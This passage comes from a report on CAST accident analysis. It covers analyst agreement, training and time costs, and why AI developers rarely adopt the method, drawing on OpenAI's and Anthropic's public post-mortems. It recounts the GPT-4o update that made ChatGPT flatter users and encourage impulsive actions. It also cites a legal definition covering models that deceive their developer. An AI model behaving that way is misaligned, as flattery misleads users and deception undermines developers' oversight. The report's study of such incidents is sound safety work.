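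The tribunal, which had not used CAST, recommended writing the minimum ballast into the operations manual. The ferry's owner wrote that manual and, according to the audit board, had left out both the ballast and the total load. Kwon and Leveson also want the manual corrected, but their direct channel would work even if the owner left the figure out again. An analyst who had left the register off the diagram could easily have reached the tribunal's recommendation, but would have had no obvious way to arrive at the direct channel.

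Most evidence about independently drawn CAST structures comes from the Sewol ferry accident, because there are few other cases. Hulme and colleagues' review found six journal articles applying STAMP or CAST to accidents, and each covered a different accident. One compared STAMP with root-cause analysis on the same hospital medication error, but the same researchers did both analyses, so it tested the methods rather than agreement between analysts. The number of flaws per study ranged from 14 to 71, which could reflect differences in the accidents, the sources or the analysts.

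### Three teams and one hospital error

A workshop in Scotland comes closer to an experiment, although it used AcciMap rather than CAST. In *An evaluation of the formalised AcciMap approach for accident analysis in healthcare*, Igene, Johnson and Long divided 15 patient-safety and risk staff from the National Health Service into three teams of five. After an hour of training, each team had two hours to analyse a mix-up at an American hospital, where staff had started an invasive heart procedure on a 67-year-old woman because they had confused her with another patient with a similar name. The teams received a timeline of events but not the original investigators' analysis.

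Team A drew 15 causal links, Team B 31 and Team C 21. Only one link appeared on all three maps, from staff misidentifying the patient to the wrong patient having the procedure, and it is barely more than a description of the incident. The teams had no links in common between the organizational level and the external level above it.

Some of the disagreement comes from grouping. Team A listed 3 factors close to the events, Team B 13 and Team C 7, but Team A had combined several staff members' missed identity checks into one factor. More of the disagreement comes from a lack of evidence. The timeline contained nothing explicit about pressures from outside the hospital, so the teams guessed. Teams B and C suggested waiting-time targets, and Team A suggested the legal implications of informed consent. Investigators who could interview managers would have had to guess less. CAST analysts working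 only from a post-mortem would also have to guess, since post-mortems seldom cover what happened above the engineering team.

The recommendations matched a little better than the links. Teams A and C both recommended safety briefings, B and C recommended a stronger consent process, and A and B recommended a review of the computer systems, which did not share patient information. No recommendation appeared on all three lists.

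Igene and colleagues also compared the teams' analyses with an external expert review. The expert recommended new policy and training on identifying patients, and changes to help junior staff challenge senior ones. No team recommended either, although all three had listed misidentification as a factor, the only one on which everybody agreed. Teams A and C had also noted that staff did not challenge authority. Team A did propose a pause before surgery, which might have caught the error.

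### Should analysts agree?

Researchers who test accident analysis methods mostly assume that independent analysts should reach the same findings. Filho and colleagues count reliability among the important criteria for judging whether a method is useful. The reasoning comes from measurement. If a scale gives a different weight each time, at most one reading can be right, and nobody can tell which. By this argument, a company whose two analysts identify different causes has no grounds for spending money on either set. Combining the sets doesn't help if the extra findings are mostly mistakes, so the researchers who ran the controlled experiment are wary of pooling.

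The opposing view is that a control structure is a tool for raising questions. Kwon and Leveson describe CAST as a framework for understanding the whole accident process, and a participant in the Scottish workshop valued the AcciMap because it gave staff a way to start discussions with senior management. Different lists of causes usually don't contradict each other the way two different weights for one object would, so Team B's 31 links and Team A's 15 could all be correct. In their 2017 version, Filho and colleagues found that each study's recommendations reflected the analyst's focus and knowledge. People who want a measuring instrument will see that as a defect, while those who want good questions will see it as a reason to ask a second analyst.

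Overlap figures can't show whether the factors that only one analyst listed are real. Suppose two analysts list 20 factors each and have 13 in common, an overlap of 65%. Together they have 27 distinct factors. If all 27 are real and the analysts worked independently, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31. Each analyst has then found about 65% of the total, and pooling the lists raises coverage to 88%. If only the 13 shared factors are real, 14 of the 27 entries in the pooled list are spurious. To find out which is closer to the truth, someone has to check the 14 unshared factors against logs and interviews.

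The optimistic calculation also depends on the analysts being independent, which they rarely are. They tend to read the same official report, and will all miss whatever its writers missed. The audit board attributed the Sewol's sharp turn to the helmsman's inappropriate steering. In April 2025, The Maritime Executive's *Safety Panel Rules That Sewol Sinking Started With a Steering Failure* reported that the latest investigation had instead found a steering failure, after which the cargo shifted and the ferry was not stable enough to survive. According to Baird Maritime, that panel finished its work in November 2024, ten years after the disaster.

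Kwon and Leveson had noted that how the helmsman made the final turn was "still in question", but their recommendations do not mention the steering gear. If two analysts had both copied the finding of helmsman error from the audit report, they would have counted as agreeing. The findings about ballast and cargo hold up better, since poor stability still explains why the ferry could not recover from the turn.

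A disagreement between analyses matters mainly if it changes what someone would repair. Differences in naming usually don't. The three Scottish teams described the hospital's computer problem as incompatible systems, as systems "not communicating with one another" and as separate systems that did not communicate, and any of these descriptions would lead an engineer to the same repair. Differences in grouping are mostly harmless too, unless the grouped items need different repairs. For example, Team A's single box for missed identity checks covers nurses and doctors who each had a different chance to notice the mistake.

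In the workshop, the level at which a team placed a problem did not reliably predict what it recommended. Team B put the computer problem at the level of physical events, while Teams A and C put it at the organizational level, where Igene and colleagues think it belongs. Yet Team B recommended that the systems share information, and Team C recommended nothing about them. This is a single example from another method, but it suggests that a low hit rate for placing factors may overstate how much two analysts would disagree about what to do.

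Leaving out a controller, however, removes every recommendation about it, as with the release committee in the chatbot example or the coast guard's rescue work. The case for demanding agreement is strong here, even though the two analyses don't contradict each other, because managers who receive the shorter one can't know what it lacks. Analysts can reduce the risk by comparing their lists of controllers before analyzing causes, which takes far less work than comparing finished analyses. The published overlap figures don't help much with this problem because they don't distinguish factors lost with a missing controller from those an analyst merely overlooked.

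## Training trials and records of time spent

A second analyst may catch a controller that the first left out, but also adds work to every analysis. To judge whether a second analyst is worthwhile, a company needs to know how long a full CAST analysis takes and how much training its analysts need first. Researchers have described the training in some detail but have published very little about how long the analysis takes.

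### Learning CAST at a nuclear regulator

Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory*, describe a trial at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants. The NRC invited more than 60 of its staff, from summer hires to people with over 20 years' experience. They first practised in two seminar sessions, in five randomly assigned groups, on a fictional accident put together from real incidents. In later workshops, groups of two to five applied CAST to two real events. An expert facilitator answered questions about the method and, after each step, reviewed every group's results with all the groups.

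The workshop ended with a comparison of the groups' findings with the official event reports and root-cause analyses. Participants noted that the official documents lacked most of the groups' findings, including the reasons behind unsafe actions, wrong assumptions by operators and engineers, and weaknesses in management.

This is encouraging, but nobody tried the same task with another method. A comparison group doing root-cause analysis, with as much time and an equally good facilitator, might also have found causes that the original investigators missed. Thomas and colleagues call the causes real but describe no follow-up at the plants to check them. Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook* and teaches Leveson's methods, so he was not a neutral judge of the results. The survey adds little because its questions were yes-or-no. Every participant who answered agreed that they had understood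 the sessions and that the NRC would benefit from CAST, yet several participants reported being confused.

The finding about team size is the most relevant to effort. All the teams identified causes, but teams of about four or more produced the most consistent results. Thomas and colleagues don't define consistency or give a score for it. The facilitator went over everyone's results after each step, so the groups heard one another's answers before they continued, and their later steps were not independent.

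Attendance may explain part of the difference between small and large teams. About a third of participants missed sessions, and attendance had the most influence on how well people learned. If absences were random, the chance that no member had attended every session was one in nine for a pair and one in 81 for a team of four. A benefit from team size itself is still plausible, because a larger team is more likely to include someone who would think of adding the release committee in the chatbot example. The CAST Handbook also recommends interdisciplinary teams.

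One point of confusion was "keeping things at the appropriate level" of abstraction. Thomas and colleagues say this sometimes troubles beginners who are experts in the details of a system but less used to working from the top down. They suggest starting with an accident from another industry, so that participants can't rely on technical knowledge, and moving gradually towards familiar cases. Software engineers analysing their own service would probably have the same difficulty, since they could easily fill a diagram with servers and leave little room for the teams that run them.

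Thomas and colleagues conclude that people need supervised practice, not only reading and presentations, to become proficient. They say the trial was too short to produce skilled practitioners. They don't report how long the sessions lasted or how long each group spent on an event. One participant wrote that senior managers might have to be convinced that the gain in safety was "cost-justified" compared with existing practice, but the trial produced no cost figures.

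### The few recorded times

One of the few recorded durations for a CAST analysis comes from a European exercise in which volunteer teams applied different methods to past accidents, most of them at chemical plants. Maureen Wood's team chose the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England. On an evaluation form in *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise* (Wood, 2018), Wood entered "2" as the duration for CAST and "15" for Tripod Beta, a method for working out which safety barriers failed and why. The final report, which has the same title (Allford and Wood, 2021), lists both figures under days.

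Two days is probably too low for a company starting from nothing. Wood regarded CAST as an addition to an analysis of direct causes, which her team had already done. The Joint Research Centre (2018), the European Commission's science service, published notes in which a member of the team wrote that CAST "seemed easy" after the Tripod analysis. The team had also spent a day on a timeline. If all the earlier work was necessary, the total was 18 days. Some of it surely wasn't, since Tripod has steps that CAST does not need, so the true figure for this accident is between 2 and 18 days. Wood does not say whether the two days were one person's working time or calendar time.

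The team also worked from finished investigation reports, so it spent none of this time on interviews. Both Wood and the person who wrote the notes were unsure whether they had applied the method properly. They may have skipped steps, so their short times are weak evidence that CAST is quick.

The rest of the exercise adds little precision, because Allford and Wood recorded durations only as days, weeks or months. Six of the original eleven teams finished, and the organizers blamed delays on scarce resources and competing priorities. Participants were volunteers, so the delays reflect their spare time more than the methods. But if teams with slower methods were more likely to give up, the published durations are too short.

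In *Accident Analysis Models and Methods*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) advise safety professionals that methods like CAST seem to take more resources than older ones and need considerable knowledge of both the theory and the system. They cite earlier studies but give no hours. They also suggest that such methods may be inefficient for accidents in simple systems, a reasonable warning for a company with many small outages.

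Published case studies seldom show how long a CAST analysis takes. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, applies all five steps to an AI incident but does not report the time spent. A student's thesis usually takes months, but most of that time may be spent learning the method and writing.

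As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a log of the hours spent on a full CAST analysis, from the first interview to the final recommendations. Timings exist for some shortened analyses, such as a 27-hour analysis of a road closure.

### Evidence gathering comes on top

Most published CAST analyses start from the official report of an investigation that someone else paid for, but a company analysing its own incident has to collect the evidence itself. The closest thing to a timed example comes from *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap* (Underwood, 2013), which used a training exercise at Cranfield University to test CAST. Four teams, with 34 trainees in total, investigated a simulated accident in which a train had hit two track workers and killed one.

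Each team had 1.75 hours to examine the site and another 1.75 hours for planned interviews. The second day was for analysis, which two of the teams did with STAMP, and the remaining half day was for presenting the findings. Gathering evidence took about 30 person-hours per team, assuming all eight or nine members worked throughout. But the organizers had fixed the timetable and supplied the witnesses. In a real company, investigators may wait days for an interview and then find they need to talk to someone else.

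CAST also requires evidence that other investigators may not have collected. When Underwood and a colleague analysed the 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in England, they found more than twenty roles for the control structure, but the official report did not give all the responsibilities, controls and feedback for each, or the history they needed to trace how the railway had changed over time. Underwood notes that the official investigators might have had too few resources to collect this information even if they had been using STAMP. He and his colleague also lacked the resources to each analyse the accident independently with every method, which would have told them more about how far analysts agree.

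Leveson, who invented CAST, had the same problem when she analysed the Moerdijk explosion for the European exercise. In a summary published by the Joint Research Centre (2018), she reports several dozen questions about why the accident happened that the accident report had left unanswered. She could only speculate about how Shell's safety culture and safety management had contributed. An investigator inside the company would have had to interview someone or search for documents to answer each question, so the list gives some idea of the work that a desk analysis leaves out.

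Reviewing the results also takes time. Leveson acknowledges in the same summary that CAST analyses are long and don't give a simple picture of what went wrong. Some members of the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the number of recommendations when they saw a CAST analysis of the Asiana Airlines crash at San Francisco. Among the other analysts in the Moerdijk team, two wanted more proof of Leveson's claim that CAST gives more useful information than other methods, and another argued that nobody needs a complete method to study a single point. No one recorded how many hours managers or colleagues spent reading a CAST analysis and deciding what to do about it.

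### What Google's figure covers

Google engineers give a figure that technology companies are likely to find more relevant. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, they write that they used STPA, not CAST, to analyse some of Google's most complex systems with "relatively little effort (think: engineer-weeks of work per analysis)" and found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to trouble. They don't say how many weeks each analysis took, or whether the figure includes review, repairs or the training courses that Google runs.

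The figure only partly applies to CAST. Both methods require a control structure, and a company that already has one from an STPA analysis could reuse much of it after an incident. But an STPA analyst then considers every control action in the diagram. Google's engineers list four ways an action can be unsafe, so for a diagram with ten control actions, the analyst has 40 questions to answer before writing any scenarios. A CAST analyst has one loss to explain and can skip most of those questions, so this part of the work should take less time.

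On the other hand, an STPA analyst can work out from the design what would happen if the release committee never heard about users' complaints. After the chatbot incident, a CAST analyst has to find out what the committee's members knew on each of the three days, and why nobody had thought to send them the complaints. That requires interviews with people who may remember badly or worry about blame. CAST could therefore take more or less time than an STPA analysis of the same system, depending mainly on how hard the evidence is to get.

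The table shows how little of a full analysis the available figures cover.

| Time | What it covers | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Placing and classifying 17 supplied factors on a finished diagram | Limit set by the researchers in the controlled CAST experiment |
| 3.5 hours per team | Site visit and planned interviews for a simulated accident | Course timetable (Underwood) |
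| 1 day per team | Analysis of the simulated accident, with STAMP for two teams | Course timetable (Underwood) |
| 2 days | CAST from published reports, after an analysis of direct causes | One user's entry on a form (Wood) |
| "Engineer-weeks" | One STPA analysis of a Google system | Rough figure from Google's engineers (USENIX) |
| No figure | Interviews and review for a real CAST analysis | |

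Three of these times were set in advance and the other two are users' own figures, so none of them measures how long analysts needed.

A company can still make a rough budget, as long as it treats the numbers as guesses. Suppose four people analyse the chatbot incident and each spends two eight-hour days on modelling, which comes to 64 hours. They also hold twelve one-hour interviews, each with two interviewers and a combined two hours of preparation and notes. Including the interviewees' time, the interviews take 60 hours. The total is 124 hours, or about three weeks of one person's work, before any training, technical investigation or review. With 24 interviews, it would be 184 hours. The two days of modelling come from Wood's form and may not apply to a group that has to discuss each decision. All the other inputs are invented.

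### Who needs to know what

The time an analysis takes also depends on who does it. An analysis requires knowledge of the method and of the system involved, and a group of beginners may also need a facilitator to help them apply the method without supplying the answers. One person could have expertise in the method, the system and facilitation, but most companies would need more than one person to cover all three.

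The NRC trial suggests that beginners can learn enough about the method in a few sessions to draw a preliminary control structure and suggest causes beyond the immediate events, but becoming comfortable with it takes longer. Underwood asked six trainees from the Cranfield course, all from aviation, to analyse the simulated rail accident with STAMP. They had attended his lectures on accident analysis methods and seen a worked example of CAST. One had more than 20 years' experience and had analysed over 100 incidents. Underwood concluded from their analyses and comments that the method did not meet practitioners' needs for ease of use or for a clear diagram of the accident. The group was small, and newer trainees might find the method easier because Leveson has published the CAST Handbook since the 2013 study. In 2018, Wood thought Leveson's tutorial was very good, but only for "confident learners".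 Researchers have not established how many analyses beginners must complete before they can work well alone.

The NRC participants' professional backgrounds seemed to make little difference to how well they learned CAST, although people who knew about past events and investigations learned faster. But learning CAST is different from finding the right causes with it, and Thomas and colleagues recommend teams with varied knowledge for the analysis itself.

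Walsh and Schulker analysed an incident in which a health system used a machine-learning model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The developers had trained the model on past insurance claims to predict future costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients in the programme were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Walsh and Schulker explain that some groups make less use of essential care, so their claims understate how ill they are. An analyst who knew only machine learning could have checked that the model predicted costs accurately and found nothing wrong, while someone who understood how patients use health care would have been more likely to question the choice of costs.

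But experts on a system aren't necessarily good investigators. Allford and Wood report that many chemical companies and public authorities know process safety well but lack expertise in accident investigation, partly because they have few major accidents to practise on. Engineers at a large software company, by contrast, may write post-mortems every week. This should help them with timelines and technical evidence, but it gives them less experience of asking managers why a decision seemed sensible at the time.

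The evidence on facilitators is the hardest to interpret. Every group in the NRC workshops had access to one, so the trial cannot show how much worse they would have done without one. Wood's team apparently had no facilitator and finished its analysis unsure whether it was right. A facilitator can settle such doubt and stop a group from spending an afternoon on the wrong level of detail. But if the same person guides every analysis, the groups may agree partly because they share that person's habits about where to look, and they could all miss the same controller.

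## Why AI developers rarely use CAST: interviews, surveys and published incident reports

Investigators in aviation, rail and other long-regulated industries have also been slow to take up CAST, so the reasons can't all be specific to AI companies. For his 2013 thesis on this problem, Underwood reviewed the research on STAMP and two similar models, interviewed safety professionals about the methods they used, and had six trainees try STAMP. The interviews also appear in a journal article by Underwood and Waterson (2013), *Systemic accident analysis*.

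### What safety professionals say

Underwood interviewed 42 people in ten countries, for 70 minutes on average. Of these, 17 worked in health and safety, ten specialised in human factors, nine investigated accidents full-time and six were researchers. The industries they knew best included rail, aviation, healthcare and nuclear power, but not software. He recruited people who were easy to reach, so the number who mentioned a particular barrier is only a rough guide to how much it matters.

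Most of the practitioners had never heard of STAMP. Researchers describe such methods mainly in journals and at conferences, but when Underwood asked how people kept up to date, only 23% of practitioners named research literature, compared with all of the researchers. One accident investigator recalled that practitioners at a conference had called the papers on investigation "actually meaningless".

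Knowing about the method would not have been enough to make people use it. Eighteen of the 42 people said that analysis methods were not designed with practitioners in mind, 16 wanted evidence that a method worked in practice, 11 mentioned the time an analysis takes, and 11 said that company policy affected their choice of method. The most common theme, raised by 19 people, was that the need to hold someone accountable influenced how they analysed accidents. CAST is poorly suited to that because it explains why each person's decision seemed reasonable. But some of the 19 said they preferred to avoid blame or had instructions to do so, which would favour CAST.

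Disagreement between analysts seems to have worried them less. Usability accounted for 54% of the features people wanted in a method, validity for 27% and reliability for only 4%. (These are probably shares of all the features mentioned.) Reliability mattered to some people who had to defend their findings. A human factors specialist said that anyone who tried to prove a system safe with an AcciMap would "get laughed out of the room", because the method was too subjective.

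Underwood identified five likely barriers from the research literature: little validation, analyst bias, limited guidance, heavy demands on time and skill, and the consequences of not assigning blame. The bias he described was partly that analysts choose a method that suits how they already think. He found that limited guidance could attract some users, who liked the freedom, but put off teams that needed consistent results. He noted that Leveson's 2012 book had provided some of the missing guidance, and her later handbook has probably lowered this barrier further.

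*'Accident investigation in the wild'* (Underwood, Waterson and Braithwaite, 2016) also reports a trial with six trainees, who had two hours, including a briefing. Some got stuck drawing the control structure. One said, "It took me three attempts to even draw it", and another never drew one. On a scale from 0 to 6, the trainees rated STAMP 5.0 on average for analysing organizational issues but 2.3 for being easy to understand.

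The high score for organizational issues is hard to reconcile with what the trainees produced. Of the 21 entries they made above the level of physical equipment, 16 were frontline staff or teams. Only one trainee listed any company managers, and that trainee did not analyse them. The exercise may have contained little evidence about management, and the trainees had only two hours. But a company could easily get the same result from a hurried first attempt, and would then have spent extra time on CAST without learning much about its own decisions.

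All four trainees who joined the later discussion wanted a timeline in the diagram. Underwood had told the group to skip CAST's timeline step because their teams had already made one, which may partly explain this complaint. Two of the four said they would not use STAMP in future. Their reasons included the resources it needs, their employers' existing methods and a reluctance to try something new on a real accident.

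A later study found that preferences for accident analysis methods vary by job. Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021), in *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, consulted 29 safety experts, 11 in interviews and 18 in focus groups. Researchers preferred methods that cover the whole system. Practitioners preferred methods that were easy to use and came with lists of categories. Investigators and safety managers wanted broad coverage and clear guidance. Much of the study was about another method, FRAM, which models how everyday variations in work combine to cause accidents. The study therefore supports Underwood's general point more than any specific claim about CAST.

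Investigators can find organizational causes without CAST. Underwood analysed the Grayrigg derailment with STAMP, AcciMap and an investigation model based on the "Swiss cheese" model, in which accidents pass through holes in several layers of defence. He concluded that the Swiss cheese version could also support an analysis of the whole system. An AI company with a good existing method might therefore gain less from switching to CAST than Leveson's supporters expect. However, one health and safety professional singled out highly automated systems that depend on reliable software as a case where STAMP "makes absolute sense".

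### What AI practitioners say

The closest evidence from AI companies concerns STPA. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with 30 machine-learning practitioners at six companies about how they assessed social and ethical risks. The interviewers then introduced STPA and failure mode and effects analysis, an older method that lists how each part or step could fail. They spent about five minutes introducing each method and about ten discussing it. No participant was an expert in safety engineering, so the study records first impressions.

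Many of those impressions were favourable. Participants liked having a structure for work that their companies mostly did ad hoc, and several valued STPA's attention to connections between systems and people. But they doubted whether their employers could use it. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might have to hire a new type of person and change their incentives. Others wanted concrete evidence of STPA's benefits before exploring it.

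Two of the difficulties participants described also apply to CAST. A research scientist found it very hard to get people to "write down a model of the entire system", which is roughly what an analyst does in CAST's second step. Participants also saw two ways to draw the control structure: around the company's internal processes or around people's interactions with the product. In the invented chatbot incident, drawing it around interactions with the product would have left out the release committee. Engineers who think of "the system" as the product might make that choice without noticing.

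Incentives came up repeatedly. Product teams earn recognition for launches, so they can see risk work as a delay. An ethics analyst said these teams "just want to launch the product". Some companies let teams opt in to ethical review, and people who assessed a system did not always have the authority to act on their findings. These comments are about preventing harm before release. After a public failure, managers may be more willing to spend time on an explanation, but they may also want it to be short.

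A much larger review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the same problems persisted. It covered 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025, of which 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI (work on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety), and companies had made it more routine. But many practitioners still lacked the expertise, training and support to do it well. Only two of the studies included controlled experiments, so the review is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of what would help.

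Neither study included questions about CAST. An AI company that lacks people to assess a model's fairness probably also lacks people trained to investigate its managers' decisions, but that is an inference.

CAST would also have to compete with an existing routine. In the incidents covered by *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, engineers detected a problem, diagnosed it with root-cause analysis, fixed it and then held a post-mortem. This order suits an urgent outage, but the team has already settled on a cause by the time the post-mortem starts. A CAST analyst would have to reopen a question that everyone else considered closed. The routine does cover some organizational problems, though. The researchers also looked at how clearly staff escalated incidents and how well teams coordinated.

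### OpenAI's sycophancy update

Public post-mortems show what AI developers explain about incidents without using CAST. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It first published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it promised changes to training, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and guardrails. On 2 May it published a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

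The longer account covers much of what a CAST analyst would look for, including why the launch seemed reasonable. The model had done well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no evaluation before release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched, which it later described as "the wrong call".

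OpenAI also named causes beyond this one decision. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work had not become part of the release process. Problems with a model's personality were not grounds for blocking a launch. People had also begun to use ChatGPT for personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so the consequences of flattery had grown. A CAST analyst would record this shift as a change over time.

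The main gap in OpenAI's account is in the control structure. OpenAI writes that "we" decided to launch, but does not say who made the decision, whether the expert testers could have stopped the launch, or whether anyone was working to a release date. An analyst would need to separate that "we" into at least the testers, the people who summarised the results and the people who approved the update. If, for example, the testers' doubts reached the approvers as one line beneath a page of good scores, OpenAI would need to change how it reports such doubts as well as tell everyone to value expert testing more.

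### Anthropic's post-mortems of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, is more technical. From early August, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and found three bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but after engineers changed how they balanced traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour.

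Another of the bugs illustrates what CAST calls a flawed process model. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a fault that sometimes discarded the most likely next word. In August they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the root cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been masking a second fault, which now affected users. An investigator who stopped at the second fault would repair the software but not learn how engineers decide that a workaround is no longer needed.

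Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The company knew that complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them to recent changes. The company in the invented chatbot case had a similar gap in its feedback.

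The table compares the two 2025 accounts with CAST's five steps.

| CAST step | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, hazard and timeline | Clear account of the harm, with dates | Clear dates, with shares of requests affected |
| Control structure | No diagram; testers, trial users and "we" | No diagram; engineers, users and "we" |
| Each controller's beliefs and context | Good on why the launch seemed sensible, but not on who decided | Good on engineers' beliefs and limits, with little about managers |
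| Systemic factors | Several, including research kept apart from release checks | Several, including weak links between complaints and changes |
| Improvement program | Six changes, with no named owners | Three groups of changes, with no named owners |

Neither company explained how it would check whether its changes had worked, although Anthropic's plan to run quality evaluations continuously on live systems would give its engineers feedback they had lacked.

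In April 2026, Anthropic published another post-mortem about its coding tool, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated product changes, each affecting different users at different times. In one, engineers meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

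In another of the changes, Anthropic deliberately reduced the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March so that it would respond faster. According to the software publication LeadDev, the company later acknowledged this was a mistake. Users could get worse results without any component failing. A CAST analyst would ask what the people who chose the setting believed users would give up for speed, and what information could have corrected that belief sooner.

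The incidents of 2025 and 2026 had different technical causes, so the second incident doesn't show that the repairs after the first one failed. But in both, several changes overlapped, users saw different symptoms, and their complaints prompted the investigation. An analyst who treated each bug separately could miss a cause that both incidents might share, such as how Anthropic connects complaints with recent releases.

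Neither of the 2025 accounts mentions CAST or STPA, but this is weak evidence about what the companies do in private. The companies wrote for customers and might have left out a control structure, the names of decision-makers and the owners of repairs even if an internal report contained them. Developers also choose which incidents to write about. The claim that they rarely use CAST therefore rests on a lack of public examples. Google's reliability engineers have published accounts of using STPA, so a large technology company can adopt Leveson's methods and discuss them in public.

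### Release pace

Fast releases are the most obvious explanation for why developers don't use CAST, but the evidence is indirect. OpenAI's post-mortem mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly a year. Smaller changes can come faster. Anthropic made two of the changes behind the 2026 complaints 22 days apart, on 4 and 26 March. Machine-learning practitioners have said that launch schedules discourage risk work, but no study has shown that these schedules discourage the use of CAST.

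The pace does not make a CAST analysis impossible either. The invented 124-hour budget for the chatbot incident would fit into 22 days if four analysts could arrange all their interviews quickly. A more likely problem is that people lose interest. OpenAI published its longer account four days after it began to withdraw the update, while it was still working out what had gone wrong. By the time a fuller analysis was ready, the engineers might be busy with another model and consider the old one irrelevant. That would be a fair reason to dismiss a finding about the old model's training data, but a finding that nobody passes complaints to the people who approve releases would still be relevant.

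Frequent changes also make the investigation harder. Anthropic's engineers had trouble diagnosing the 2025 bugs partly because the bugs overlapped and produced contradictory reports. When failures overlap, an analyst may have to explain several at once, and this will happen more often at a company that releases frequently.

### Legal exposure

CAST analysts are supposed to avoid blame, but their reports could still be legally damaging. A full analysis lists each manager's unsafe decisions and mistaken beliefs, and the warnings that never arrived. A lawyer for an injured user could quote all of this. Some AI companies may therefore prefer not to have such a document, but this is an inference.

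The direct evidence on legal pressure comes from other industries. One of the people Underwood interviewed described analyses done mainly to help decide whether a prosecution would succeed. Another said that managers who investigate accidents in their own departments are unlikely to examine themselves or their superiors. A health and safety professional said that clients had told him to use their tools in ways that kept "black spots" off their safety records. In the AI interviews, a program manager said that some teams worried about being liable for a wrong decision about fairness. That worry is related but doesn't concern incident reports.

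OpenAI admitted that it had made the wrong decision, so such fears don't always prevail. The admission may have been easier to publish because it named no individual or department. A CAST report could also leave out names, but it would lose most of its value if it described all the controllers as a single "we".

### Outsiders' access to evidence

The barrier with the strongest evidence is limited access to incident information, which affects outsiders more than developers. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that existing incident databases rely largely on public information and usually lack sensitive material that an investigator might need, such as an agent's written reasoning. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, note that these databases cover many industries and lack an accident investigation system like aviation's.

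For CAST, records of how the company works matter as much as technical logs. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list records that would help, including risk assumptions, oversight structures, and the routes by which staff approve changes or escalate problems. Outsiders can seldom get these records. Someone analysing the sycophancy update from OpenAI's account alone could include the expert testers in a control structure diagram but would have to guess whom they reported to.

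Investigators inside the company can still lack access to the information they need. Anthropic's engineers could not freely read the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Underwood also notes that an investigator may be too junior to interview senior managers, or may need documents that belong to a supplier. An AI developer whose model runs inside other companies' products could face both obstacles in the same investigation.

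### Reporting deadlines

Regulators have begun to require incident reports, and a developer with only a few days to file one may not have time for a long analysis first. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main rules. New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition of a reportable incident. The RAISE deadline, the start dates and what the two state laws require in a report come from the laws themselves.

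| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models | The same kind of incident as in California |
| Deadline | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
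| Does the report need a cause? | A likely cause at first, with root causes in the final report | No, a short description is enough | No, a short description is enough |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has published a template for these reports.

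These deadlines are probably not a major reason companies avoid CAST. The state laws require a notice, which a company can send before it knows the cause. Under the EU's approach, it can report a likely cause first and investigate afterwards. Few everyday failures have to be reported anyway. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from loss of control or stolen models, harm from catastrophic risks, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that raises those risks. On the published facts, the sycophancy update and Anthropic's bugs probably would not have met this definition, so the companies were free to choose their timetable and method.

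The rules could still influence which method companies use. The Commission's template includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and a developer can answer both by naming a software fault. Ezell and colleagues found that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models called for root-cause analysis without describing how to do it. CAST could satisfy such a requirement, but so could a much shallower analysis. In the nuclear industry, according to one of Underwood's interviewees, regulators dictate which methods companies use. AI regulators could do the same, though they would have to be confident that the method was worth the effort.

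### Frameworks designed for AI incidents

Some researchers have proposed frameworks that fit AI systems more closely than CAST does. Ezell and colleagues designed theirs for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers. It sorts possible causes into three groups:

- System factors are choices made in development, such as the training data, the learning method, the system prompt and the code that connects the model to its tools.
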